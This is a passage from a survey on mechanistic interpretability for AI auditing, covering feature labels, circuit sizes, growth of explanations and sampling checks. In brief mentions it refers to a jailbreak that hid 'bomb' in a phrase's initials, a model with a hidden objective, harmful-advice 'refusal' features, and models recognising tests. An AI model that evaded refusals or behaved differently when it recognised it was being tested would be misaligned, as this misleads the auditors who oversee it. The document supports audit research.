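Switching off the first group made harmful advice much more common, roughly as its label suggests. Switching off the third group eliminated harmful advice, although its label also suggests an increase. None of these responses was incoherent, so the model had not simply broken down. Doubling the "safety refusal trigger" made harmful advice more than twice as common, although the label suggests it should become rarer. This last result is harder to interpret because almost a quarter of the responses were incoherent.

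The third group also shows why a correlation isn't enough to confirm a label. Across variants of the prompt, harmful advice tended to be less common when the group's attribution score was larger (correlation −0.57). That fits the label "medication safety deflection", and only the intervention revealed a problem.

A label can make an important group seem irrelevant. The researchers also applied the method to Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, where the method labelled one group in the Dallas graph "Sacramento S-capitals". Switching this group off cut the probability of "Austin" to 1%, but for 14 of the 16 groups they tested, switching the group off left the probability above 99%. The researchers describe the "Sacramento S-capitals" group as a broad one for capitals, but a person who saw only its label would have little reason to think it mattered for a question about Texas.

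A sensible label can lead a reader to expect too large an effect. In the smaller Llama model, switching off the group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, although the label makes the group sound essential to the two-step explanation. The group clearly matters, but the explanation doesn't show why the model could often answer correctly without it.

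### Replacing features with their descriptions

A more demanding test is to use the descriptions inside the model. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) for the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active on each token, and had a language model write a short description of every feature.

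They then replaced the part of the transcoder that calculates how active each feature is. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, read a passage and a feature's description, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. The researchers adjusted the ratings so that each feature's activity had the right overall distribution, kept the 32 highest, and passed them to the rest of the transcoder. If the descriptions contained everything that mattered about the features, Pythia should have predicted text about as well as it did with the original transcoder.

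The transcoder alone reduced Pythia's performance to that of an earlier version trained on about 25% of the data. With predicted activity for every feature, performance fell to that of a version trained on only 10% to 15%. This was close to the result of replacing the transcoder's output with zeros, so the descriptions were hardly more useful than no information. Repeating the experiment with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

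The main cause was that the descriptions were not specific enough. With a typical description, when a feature was inactive, Llama correctly predicted this about 80% of the time. Since 32,736 of the 32,768 features are inactive on any token, a 20% error rate would produce about 6,500 false alarms, or roughly 200 for every active feature. Adjusting the ratings removed most of the false alarms but also many of the correct predictions.

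The same arithmetic explains why a description can do well on a recognition test and still be a poor substitute for a feature. Suppose a reader using a set of descriptions correctly classifies 90% of active cases and 90% of inactive ones. The reader would score 90% on a test with equal numbers of each. On a real token, the reader would correctly identify about 29 of the 32 active features but also mark about 3,270 inactive ones as active, so fewer than one in a hundred of the features marked active would be correct.

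The result depends partly on how the ratings are adjusted. When Paulo and Belrose adjusted them with the true distribution of activity on their test data, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer's output set to zero. They think a larger sample could give a similar result without the test data, but the main experiment already needed about 327 million predictions.

It isn't clear whether descriptions have since become good enough to pass that test. Patel and colleagues' pipeline described individual features well enough for a language model to pick the right one out of ten 80% of the time. But neither they nor Arora and colleagues put activity predicted from descriptions back into a model, so their scores can't be compared with the earlier failure.

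Paulo and Belrose's experiment shows that an auditor can't treat a list of labels as a complete description of the features, especially when a claim depends on a feature being inactive. It doesn't show that short explanations of what a model does on one prompt are false, because the test is harder than writing such an explanation. The writer already knows which features are active and only has to say what they contribute.

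### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph from Ameisen and colleagues for "36+59=" shows a method quite different from the one children learn at school. One path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature labelled "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. Two other paths, one more precise than the other, use the approximate size of each number to estimate that the sum is around 92. The estimate and the last digit together point to 95. If a report says only that the model "adds the digits", readers could take it to mean the school method.

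The "_6 + _9" feature exists because a model of this kind can't recognize every sum with a given value in one step. A feature is active only when its total input is above zero. If the first number x contributes g(x), the second number y contributes h(y), and t is a threshold, the total is g(x) + h(y) − t. Adding up the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 gives

[g(1) + h(4) − t] + [g(2) + h(3) − t] = [g(1) + h(3) − t] + [g(2) + h(4) − t].

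If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one of the brackets on the right must be positive too. This means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

"It adds the digits" leaves out the estimate of the sum's size. It also suggests that the model adds 6 and 9, carries a 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1, which doesn't fit the interventions well. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it output 91. The last digit changed both times but the answer stayed in the nineties, as one would expect if a separate path supplied the approximate size. Suppressing the approximate-size features did not affect the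 last-digit path.

The exact answers are harder to explain. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the model's answer of 91 when the 9 is missing, since 6 + 6 ends in 2 and would give 92. The researchers caution against reading much into these numbers.

Even the label "_6 + _9" can mislead people into thinking that the feature responds only to written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that it was also active in other text, such as journal citations where the model could calculate the year of publication from the volume number and the year the journal started. A person who looked only at those citations might label the feature "journal citations" and miss the calculation.

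ADAG's results on addition show how much the labels depend on the evidence used. Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by their causes and effects across 10,000 addition problems. This produced labels such as "sums near 42", which are much closer to a mechanism than "digit 4". However, when they switched off or doubled one group at a time on 18 + 24, the model's most likely answer was always 42. Even without the group labelled "sums near 42", the correct answer had a probability of 94%. An explanation that says the answer depends on any one of these groups would therefore be wrong.

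### Simplified accounts and new inputs

An explanation can be right about every example its author tried and still fail on others. Suppose someone claims that a model adds the tens and the units separately and never carries. This explanation predicts the right answer on sums that don't need carrying, such as 32 + 45, so an author who tested only those would find no errors. On 36 + 59, it predicts 85 instead of 95.

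Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar problem with simplified models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like those in training but less closely on new kinds of input. An auditor making claims about unusual prompts should therefore test the explanation on them, even if it does very well on ordinary ones.

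### Testing the story against the graph

To measure what a story leaves out, an auditor can compare how well people predict interventions with and without the graph. The test has four steps:

1. The auditor writes the story and saves it with the pruned graph, so that nobody can change either after seeing the results.
2. Someone else chooses the interventions. Some affect groups that the story mentions, some affect features that appear only in the graph, and some affect features chosen at random. A few should use new prompts.
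3. Three sets of readers predict the model's answer after each intervention. The first set sees only the prompt, the second also sees the story, and the third sees the prompt, the story and the pruned graph.
4. The auditor runs the interventions on the original model and calculates each set's average error.

In the addition example, a reader given only the sentence "it adds the digits" might treat a suppressed digit as zero and expect 30 + 59 = 89 or 36 + 50 = 86. A reader with the graph can see that the estimate of the sum's size doesn't depend on the last-digit features, and might predict 92 in both cases.

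| Intervention | Prediction from the story | Prediction from the graph | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the final 6 | 89 (error 9) | 92 (error 6) | 98 |
| Suppress the final 9 | 86 (error 5) | 92 (error 1) | 91 |
| Average error | 7 | 3.5 | |

The story's average error is twice the graph's. The difference of 3.5 estimates what was lost between the graph and the story, and the other 3.5 is error that remains when predicting from the graph. These predictions are only illustrations, and two interventions are far too few. A real test would need dozens of interventions, with predictions from people who didn't know the results.

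A control group of readers sees only the prompt, because many stories are easy to guess. Most people would expect a question about Dallas to involve Texas, even if they knew nothing about the model. If readers with the story do no better than the control group, the story has not helped them understand the mechanism.

Readers with the graph might also do badly because it contains too much to take in, as happened to some of the people who estimated apartment prices. The auditor can check this by having software calculate predictions from the graph's edges. If those predictions are accurate, the graph contains the information but people can't use it. If they are also poor, the problem probably arose earlier, in the transcoder or the pruning.

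The average error can be small even when the error is large in the one case that matters for safety. Suppose a story about a refusal omits a group of features, and readers therefore expect the model to still refuse when the auditor suppresses that group. If the model complies instead, the story left out something that decided the outcome.

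## How explanations grow with the task, the inputs and the model

Most of the explanations described so far cover a prompt of about ten tokens and a single word of output. Auditors will want to explain much more, and an explanation can grow for four reasons: the task is harder, the text is longer, the claim covers a wider range of inputs, or the model is larger. A developer's newest model is usually larger than the last one, attempts harder tasks and writes longer answers, so if its graphs were also bigger, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

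To isolate one source of growth, researchers have to hold the other three fixed. They also have to hold fidelity fixed, because a slightly stricter fidelity target can multiply the number of edges a circuit needs. Most of the experiments below hold only some of these fixed.

### Harder tasks

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison by finding, for each task, the smallest circuit in Qwen3-8B, an open model, whose faithfulness on that task exceeded 0.85. In the main experiments, every task's circuit had 2.5% of the model's edges. When the researchers let the sizes vary, the circuits for two spelling tasks did worse on other tasks than the fixed-size circuits had. The researchers think the fixed-size circuits contained edges that spelling doesn't need. Giving every task the same number of edges can therefore add unneeded edges to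 the circuits for easy tasks, and it hides how much the tasks differ.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuit sizes for algorithmic tasks and language benchmarks, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the figures for Llama-7B. The last column is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

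| Task | Nodes | Edges | Accuracy preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and finding the remainder after division by 113 | 198 | 3,412 | 87% |
| Factual questions | 312 | 4,891 | 85% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 487 | 9,123 | 81% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 734 | 18,456 | 74% |

On WinoGrande and HellaSwag, the circuits in three models ranged from 312 to 734 nodes and preserved between 86% and 74% of the models' accuracy. If these figures were right, the size gap between arithmetic and language circuits would be even wider at equal fidelity, because the language circuits would need more nodes to preserve as much accuracy.

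There are good reasons not to rely on the paper's results. It reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small found a 47-node circuit in four hours, but even at a million subsets per second, a search could test every subset of at most 33 nodes in that time. The accuracy measure is also too generous because it doesn't correct for guessing. WinoGrande questions have two options, so if a model got 60% of them right, a circuit that guessed at random would preserve 50/60, or 83%, of its accuracy. The method leaves out attention, which matters a great deal for pronouns, and the reference list credits Edge Pruning to the wrong researchers. Language tasks plausibly need larger circuits than arithmetic, but this paper is weak evidence for that and can't be used to estimate how much larger.

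Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, studied difficulty one token at a time, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and thousands of passages of one or two sentences. Their method, s-Trace, starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each step, it adds the connection that contributes most to one of the nodes it has already reached, stopping at a chosen number of connections. The researchers then ran the model with only those connections and compared its probabilities for every possible next token with the full model's.

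About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. A subgraph with 1% of the edges reproduced between 40% and 60% of the total probability, and going beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. Over most of this range, each equal increase in the probability reproduced multiplied the size of the subgraph by about the same factor.

These subgraphs are larger than the percentages suggest. For a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, a 100-token prompt has about 5 million edges by this method of counting. The subgraph that recovers only the top token would have about 5,000 edges, which would take a reader 84 hours to check at one minute per edge. An auditor worried about a harmful answer with a probability of 2% would probably need one of the much larger subgraphs, since the small ones reproduce little beyond the model's most likely answer.

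Harder predictions tended to need more edges, but the relationship was weak. The model's uncertainty about the next token had an average correlation of 0.22 with the amount of computation it used across the ten models, so uncertainty would account for only about 5% of the variation. Common words took less computation to predict than rare ones, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. The subgraph sizes are upper limits, because s-Trace ranks edges by the size of their contribution instead of testing their effect, and a better search might find smaller subgraphs.

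We can't infer much from either result about the tasks that worry auditors most, such as writing a program or carrying out a plan. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which compares circuits across examples and tasks, lists generation and multi-step tasks among those its experiments did not cover.

### Longer prompts and answers

A full graph grows quickly with the length of the text because attention can connect each token to every earlier one. In Kervadec and colleagues' example, the graph for 100 tokens has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. Counting the same way for 1,000 tokens gives 63,002 nodes and about 497 million edges, which is 99 times as many edges for a text ten times as long.

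How much of this growth would remain after pruning is unknown. The passages in the s-Trace experiments averaged only 40 words. If 0.1% of the edges were still enough at 1,000 tokens, the smallest useful subgraph would grow from about 5,000 edges to about 500,000. It wouldn't grow if the model relied on the same 5,000 edges however long the text was. Finding out would require measuring the smallest useful subgraph at several text lengths with the same fidelity target.

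The answer also depends on what counts as a separate part. s-Trace counts an attention head again at every token where it acts, so a head that does the same job a thousand times adds thousands of edges, even though a person could describe that job once. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model that OpenAI trained to be easy to interpret. A circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges decides whether a list in a Python program should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

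This explanation is equally short for a list of any length, and it predicts a mistake on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model would wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues tested longer lists, and the model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability that they had not analysed. An explanation can therefore stay small as the text gets longer, even though the behaviour it describes changes.

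Long answers are harder to handle than long prompts because each token of the answer needs its own graph. The earlier estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 hours for a 1,000-token answer assumed that graphs stay the same size and that the auditor reuses nothing. The table below varies both, for an answer to a 50-token prompt, on these assumptions:

- The graph for the first token takes 1.5 hours to read, the middle of the range that trained readers reported for short prompts.
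- Every graph turns out to be readable, although in practice many are not.
- Reading time either stays the same for each token or grows in proportion to the amount of text before it.
- In the middle row, the auditor has already labelled 90% of each graph after the first and can skip that part.

| What the auditor reads | Hours if graphs stay the same size | Hours if graphs grow with the text |
|---|---|---|
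| Every token, with nothing reused | 1,500 | About 16,500 |
| Every token, with 90% reused | About 150 | About 1,650 |
| 20 tokens spread evenly, with nothing reused | 30 | About 330 |

The estimates range from less than a week to more than eight years of full-time work. They depend as much on the choice of column as on the assumption about reuse, and choosing between the columns requires measuring how pruned graphs grow.

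An auditor may have time to read 20 graphs, but it's hard to know which 20 to read. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might work out a figure at token 600 and repeat it at token 1,000. The graph for token 1,000 would show that the model copied the figure, and the graph for token 600 would show how the model worked it out, perhaps from another figure at token 250. An auditor could work backwards this way through a handful of graphs, each of which treats the earlier tokens as given. That might show where the figure came from, but it wouldn't rule out that something elsewhere in the reasoning influenced the answer.

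### A wider range of inputs

An explanation of one prompt is useful for auditing mainly if it also applies to similar prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item involved but not the task itself. For each variant, they found a circuit made up of the top 5% of the model's edges and tested it on the other variants. The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small and two larger open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

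| Task | Each circuit works on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must then say what one box contains. The researchers found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B using prompts that asked about the first object in the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth, a drop that an auditor who tested only first-object prompts would have missed.

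The totals are less discouraging than they look because in 129 of the 136 pairs, at least one of the two circuits worked on both variants. A single circuit could have covered each of those pairs if the auditor had started from the right variant. In the other seven pairs, the circuits still overlapped, typically sharing 45% of all the edges in either. With that overlap, two circuits of 1,000 edges each would share about 620 edges and contain about 1,380 distinct edges together, so an explanation of both variants would have 38% more edges than an explanation of one.

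This is only a rough guide to growth because Rai and colleagues fixed the size of the circuits rather than their fidelity. Another of their experiments suggests that the fixed size was larger than some tasks needed. They found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts, again with 5% of the edges. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits for each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, and close to zero or below on the other. So the mixed circuit covered both tasks without extra edges. The model's graph has on the order of a million edges, so 5% is about 50,000, which leaves plenty of room for a second mechanism.

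An auditor could easily mistake such a circuit for one mechanism. Its high scores did not reveal that 55% of its edges appeared only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit and 28% in both. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one before looking for circuits. This grouping mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In four of those seven pairs, the circuits for the groups also divided clearly between the variants. For the rest of the 136 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

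An explanation for a class of inputs may be a collection of circuits, but counting different circuits can overstate how many mechanisms there are. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a sequence of words, repeated the first few, and checked whether the model continued with the word that had followed them before. Some sequences used common words and others used rare words. The circuits looked different, and those for the rarest words were systematically larger. Yet edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

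Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency produced different circuits that did the same thing. An auditor who counted each circuit as a separate mechanism would have thought the explanation grew with every search. It is better to test whether each circuit works on the inputs used to find the others. By that test, changing word frequency made no detectable difference to the mechanism, but changing which object a question asked about sometimes did.

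### Larger models

Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for this copying task in five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. For each size, the table shows the circuit the researchers used to set how aggressively to prune. The number of edges kept is calculated from their figures. A divergence of 0 would mean that the circuit's output matched the model's exactly.

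| Parameters | Edges in the full graph | Share kept | Edges kept | Divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 32.9% | About 440 | 0.24 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 12.2% | About 1,400 | 0.28 |
| 410 million | 80,581 | 4.3% | About 3,460 | 0.29 |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 9.4% | About 940 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2.6% | About 2,100 | 0.50 |

In two comparisons between models with almost the same fidelity, the larger model's circuit has more edges. The circuit grows by a factor of 2.5 between 160 million and 410 million parameters, and more than doubles between 1 billion and 1.4 billion. The 1-billion model has a small circuit partly because it has fewer layers and attention heads than the 410-million model, so its full graph has fewer edges. The largest model keeps only 2.6% of its edges, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a simpler explanation,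 because the full graph grows much faster than the circuit. It became seven or eight times as large in both comparisons. Two comparisons on one simple task are too few to establish a trend.

Each edge in the 1.4-billion-parameter model can carry twice as many numbers as one in the 410-million-parameter model, so a circuit in the larger model could have fewer edges and still be harder to explain.

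The choice of parts can affect the size of an explanation more than the size of the model does. Before building ADAG, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many neurons a model needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, for example to choose "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, about as few as with features from sparse autoencoders. Circuits for the same task in the same model were about 100 times larger when the parts were the numbers in each MLP layer's output.

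Using neurons also avoids error nodes, because neurons are already part of the model. But starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers still needed about 100,000 connections (edges) to exceed 80% faithfulness. At a minute each, the 200 neurons would take a little over three hours to read, and the edges about 1,700.

For the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues' software found 257 important neurons in the chat-tuned version of the model. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activity of any group but one changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital. The short account holds up well across two quite different models, but it gives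 little evidence of how explanations grow, because people chose which neurons to keep. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Developers could also try to build models that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested these models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance. On average, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same performance in an ordinary, dense model that predicted its training data equally well.

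The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges, so 32 play no part in this task. The circuit for counting brackets is smaller, although Gao and colleagues describe that task as more complex. It comes from a different model, and they simplified it by hand, so the two sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, a task that seems harder to people may not need a larger circuit.

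When the total number of weights was held fixed, making a model sparser by setting more of them to zero made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because a wider network has more possible places for the same number of connections. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

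Gao and colleagues have begun to apply the method to existing dense models. They train a sparse model alongside the dense one, with components at each layer that translate between the two, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable replacement. The results are preliminary, and an auditor would have to check the replacement against the original, as with a transcoder.

### Whether people can understand a capable model at all

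Some critics think that explanations of capable models will never be small enough for people to use. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the word "mechanistic" suggests something people can take apart and understand step by step, like clockwork, but that complex systems can't easily be reduced to simple mechanisms. They add that more than a decade of research has not produced the understanding people hoped for. Their article appeared two months after Google DeepMind announced that it was giving this kind of research lower priority. Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about the field but warn that the interpretability gap may widen as models grow.

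If a model correctly answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern, any description from which a reader could work out all the answers must contain about a million bits. Capable models have learned a vast number of facts and exceptions, so a complete explanation has to be long. For some processes, the only way to find out what happens may also be to run every step. It is an open question whether much of what language models do is like this, though the slow growth of the copying circuits is some evidence that simple behaviours are not.

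One reply is that a claim may need only part of the computation. We can predict that London will be colder in January than in July without being able to forecast the weather on a particular day next year. Similarly, the swap from Texas to California supported a presence claim without an explanation of the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly address the more ambitious hope that detailed understanding would let researchers make models behave as intended under all conditions, which requires a universal claim. Their argument is strong against universal claims and against absence claims, which require a complete search, but it is weak against presence claims. It's therefore possible to accept both the argument and the reply.

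The bracket-counting circuit helped researchers discover a mistake that the model makes and that they then found in other models. This is a modest insight into the behaviour of small models, so the claim that the field "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior" is too strong.

Models may also reuse the same parts, in which case each new explanation would take less work than the last. Some evidence supports this. When Kervadec and colleagues compared the smallest useful subgraphs for random pairs of passages, about half of the components that appeared in either subgraph appeared in both. In one model, the most frequently used 20% of components accounted for 80% of the edges.

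How much reuse helps depends on how many new parts each prompt adds. Suppose an auditor explains 100 prompts with 50 parts each. With no reuse, there are 5,000 parts to learn. If 40 of the 50 are the same every time, there are 40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040, but 10,000 prompts would still involve about 100,000. The total stays readable only if the number of new parts per prompt keeps falling. Even then, reuse saves time only if a part plays the same role wherever it appears.

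### What it would take to measure a growth law

A growth law would predict the size of an explanation before anyone has produced it. Its simplest form would be

S = c × x^α,

where S is the smallest number of parts that reaches a stated fidelity, x is whatever is growing, such as the length of the text, c is a constant, and α is how fast the explanation grows. Suppose an explanation has 50 parts today and an auditor can spend eight hours on it at a minute per part, which allows for 480 parts. The table shows how much x could increase before the explanation became too long.

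| α | If x doubles, the explanation becomes | x can increase by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as large | 92 |
| 1 | Twice as large | 9.6 |
| 2 | Four times as large | 3.1 |

If α is 0.5, a method that works for ten tokens could work for about 900, but if α is 2, it would fail before reaching 40 tokens. No measurement so far establishes which value is closer to the truth for any of the four kinds of growth.

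To measure α for tasks, researchers would need tasks whose difficulty they can adjust in equal steps, for example by lengthening a chain of facts from two links to three, four and five, or by adding digits to a sum. For models, they would need a family in which only the size changes. The Pythia models share their training data, but their numbers of layers and heads vary unevenly, which affected the edge counts. For inputs, researchers could add one variant at a time and count the new parts each one requires, after using transfer tests to exclude circuits that merely look different.

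In every case, the researchers would have to use the same kind of parts, search method and fidelity target throughout, check fidelity prompt by prompt, and repeat each search. Bayat Makou and colleagues also show that the fidelity test has to remove every connection outside the circuit. When they kept all the connections leaving the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which would make a small circuit look far better than it is.

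The four kinds of growth might also combine. Suppose an explanation needs twice as many parts when the task is twice as hard, and also when the text is twice as long. Doubling both might then triple the number of parts if the effects add, or quadruple it if they multiply. Finding out which would require an experiment that varies both. The experiment should also measure how long people take to read the explanations, because 100 parts that all follow one pattern are easier to understand than 100 unrelated ones.

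The most convincing test would be to fit the law to models with up to a billion parameters, publish a prediction for a model ten times as large, and only then look for that model's circuits. If the prediction were too low by a factor of five, an audit planned to take a week could take more than a month.

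## Checking an explanation by sampling and by AI readers

Reading an explanation with 10,000 parts would take one person about four weeks of full-time work, at a minute per part. An auditor with less time can read a random sample of the parts, test the explanation's predictions, or have AI systems do the reading. With any of these methods, the auditor may miss something that a full reading by a person would have found.

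### Reading a random sample

Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the 10,000 parts at random, checks each label against the model and finds no mistakes. If a share p of all the labels were wrong, the chance of picking 300 correct ones would be about

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This chance is 5% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is larger. The auditor can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no mistakes, the bound is 3 divided by the number of parts checked. A bound of 1% still allows about 100 wrong labels among the 10,000.

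Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a fixed fraction of automated explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones an automated check has flagged or another method has verified. Hiding this is sensible because reviewers would probably look harder at a flagged label. But a fixed fraction gives very different bounds on the error rate for explanations of different sizes. For 10,000 parts, 5% is 500 parts, and finding no mistakes gives a bound of 0.6%. For 585 parts, 5% is only 29, and finding no mistakes gives a bound of about 10%. It makes more sense to choose an acceptable error rate and calculate the sample size from it.

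These bounds hold only if the reader notices every mistake in the sample. A reader who notices only half of them could find none in 300 parts even if the true error rate were 2%. The bounds also apply only to the parts the auditor could have picked, so a sample from a pruned graph gives no information about the features that pruning removed.

A low error rate does little to support a claim that depends on a single part of the explanation. If a safety claim depends on one feature in a 585-feature graph, like the graphs that Patel and colleagues annotated, an auditor who reads 58 features at random, which takes about an hour, has a 10% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 556. If the mechanism is spread over ten features, a sample of 58 has a 65% chance of including at least one, though the auditor would still have to recognize the mechanism from that one feature.

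An auditor can also sample influential parts more often. If each part's chance of being drawn equals its share of the total influence, 300 draws without a mistake imply that wrong parts carry at most about 1% of the influence. This suits a majority claim, which is about most of the influence, not most of the labels. The table shows how weighting changes the chance of finding one decisive part among 585.

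| Decisive part's share of the influence | Found by 58 random picks | Found by 58 weighted draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |
| 0.17% (the average) | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.6% |

Weighting helps when the decisive part has more influence than average and misleads when it has less. For the soup answer from the model with the hidden objective, for example, a weighted sample would have consisted mostly of general recipe features and could easily have missed the weaker bias features that decided the answer. Neither kind of sampling can find a refusal mechanism that a prompt has switched off, because the mechanism isn't in the graph.

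A reviewer with an hour could reasonably read the 30 most influential parts, spend the remaining time on a random sample of the rest, and have software search every label for mechanisms that would make the claim false. This covers more possibilities than either kind of sampling alone, but it could still miss a weak feature with a misleading label.

### Checking predictions instead of parts

An auditor can also ignore the individual parts and test what the explanation predicts about interventions and new prompts. The auditor should fix the tests and predictions in advance, as when comparing a story with its graph. Software can often calculate the predictions from the graph, so this works even for an explanation that nobody could read.

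The score needs a baseline. In Arora and colleagues' test of Qwen3 32B, 14 of the 16 groups made almost no difference to "Austin", so someone who knew nothing about the model and always predicted "no change" would have been right 88% of the time. A fairer score is the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation avoids:

(accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

With a baseline of 87.5%, an explanation that is right 90% of the time scores only 0.2, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 0.6.

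Another useful baseline is a reader who sees only the transcript of the conversation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read the model's internal activity did no better than a reader with only the transcript. Without that comparison, an auditor might credit the internal evidence with accuracy that came from the text.

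A few successful predictions can be enough to support a presence claim if the baseline would have got them wrong. The swap from Texas to California is an example, because hardly anyone without the explanation would expect a question about Dallas to produce "Sacramento". A majority claim needs more tests, including tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

For a universal claim, the auditor can draw 300 new prompts at random from the class. If the explanation correctly predicts the model's response to all of them, it fails on at most about 1% of prompts from the same source. That would still allow about 10,000 failures in a million requests. People who want bomb-making instructions also don't choose their wording at random. The prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase would almost never appear in a random sample, but an attacker who discovered it could use it every time.

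Successful predictions give the least support to a claim that a mechanism is absent. An explanation that omits the model's ability to recognize tests can still predict every refusal if every prompt in the audit looks like a test. The auditor should therefore include many prompts that look like real use, where a wrong prediction would count against the claim. Even if every prediction is correct, the model may have a hidden mechanism that none of the chosen prompts exposed.

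### How accurate AI readers are

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes AI readers that receive a target model's activations and answer ordinary-language questions about them. These readers are language models that researchers train on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt said.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainer models to predict the results of experiments. In one task, the researchers took internal activity from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it while Qwen3-8B processed "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. They balanced the examples so that the answer changed in about half of them. In the other task, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the explainer had to predict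 the model's answer with the hint removed. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Inserted activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training greatly improved the explainers, and the copy of the target did better than a different model of similar size. The copy still got 36% of its predictions wrong in the first task, so an auditor who asked about 300 similar interventions should expect about 108 wrong answers. These explainers could help decide which experiments to run first. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

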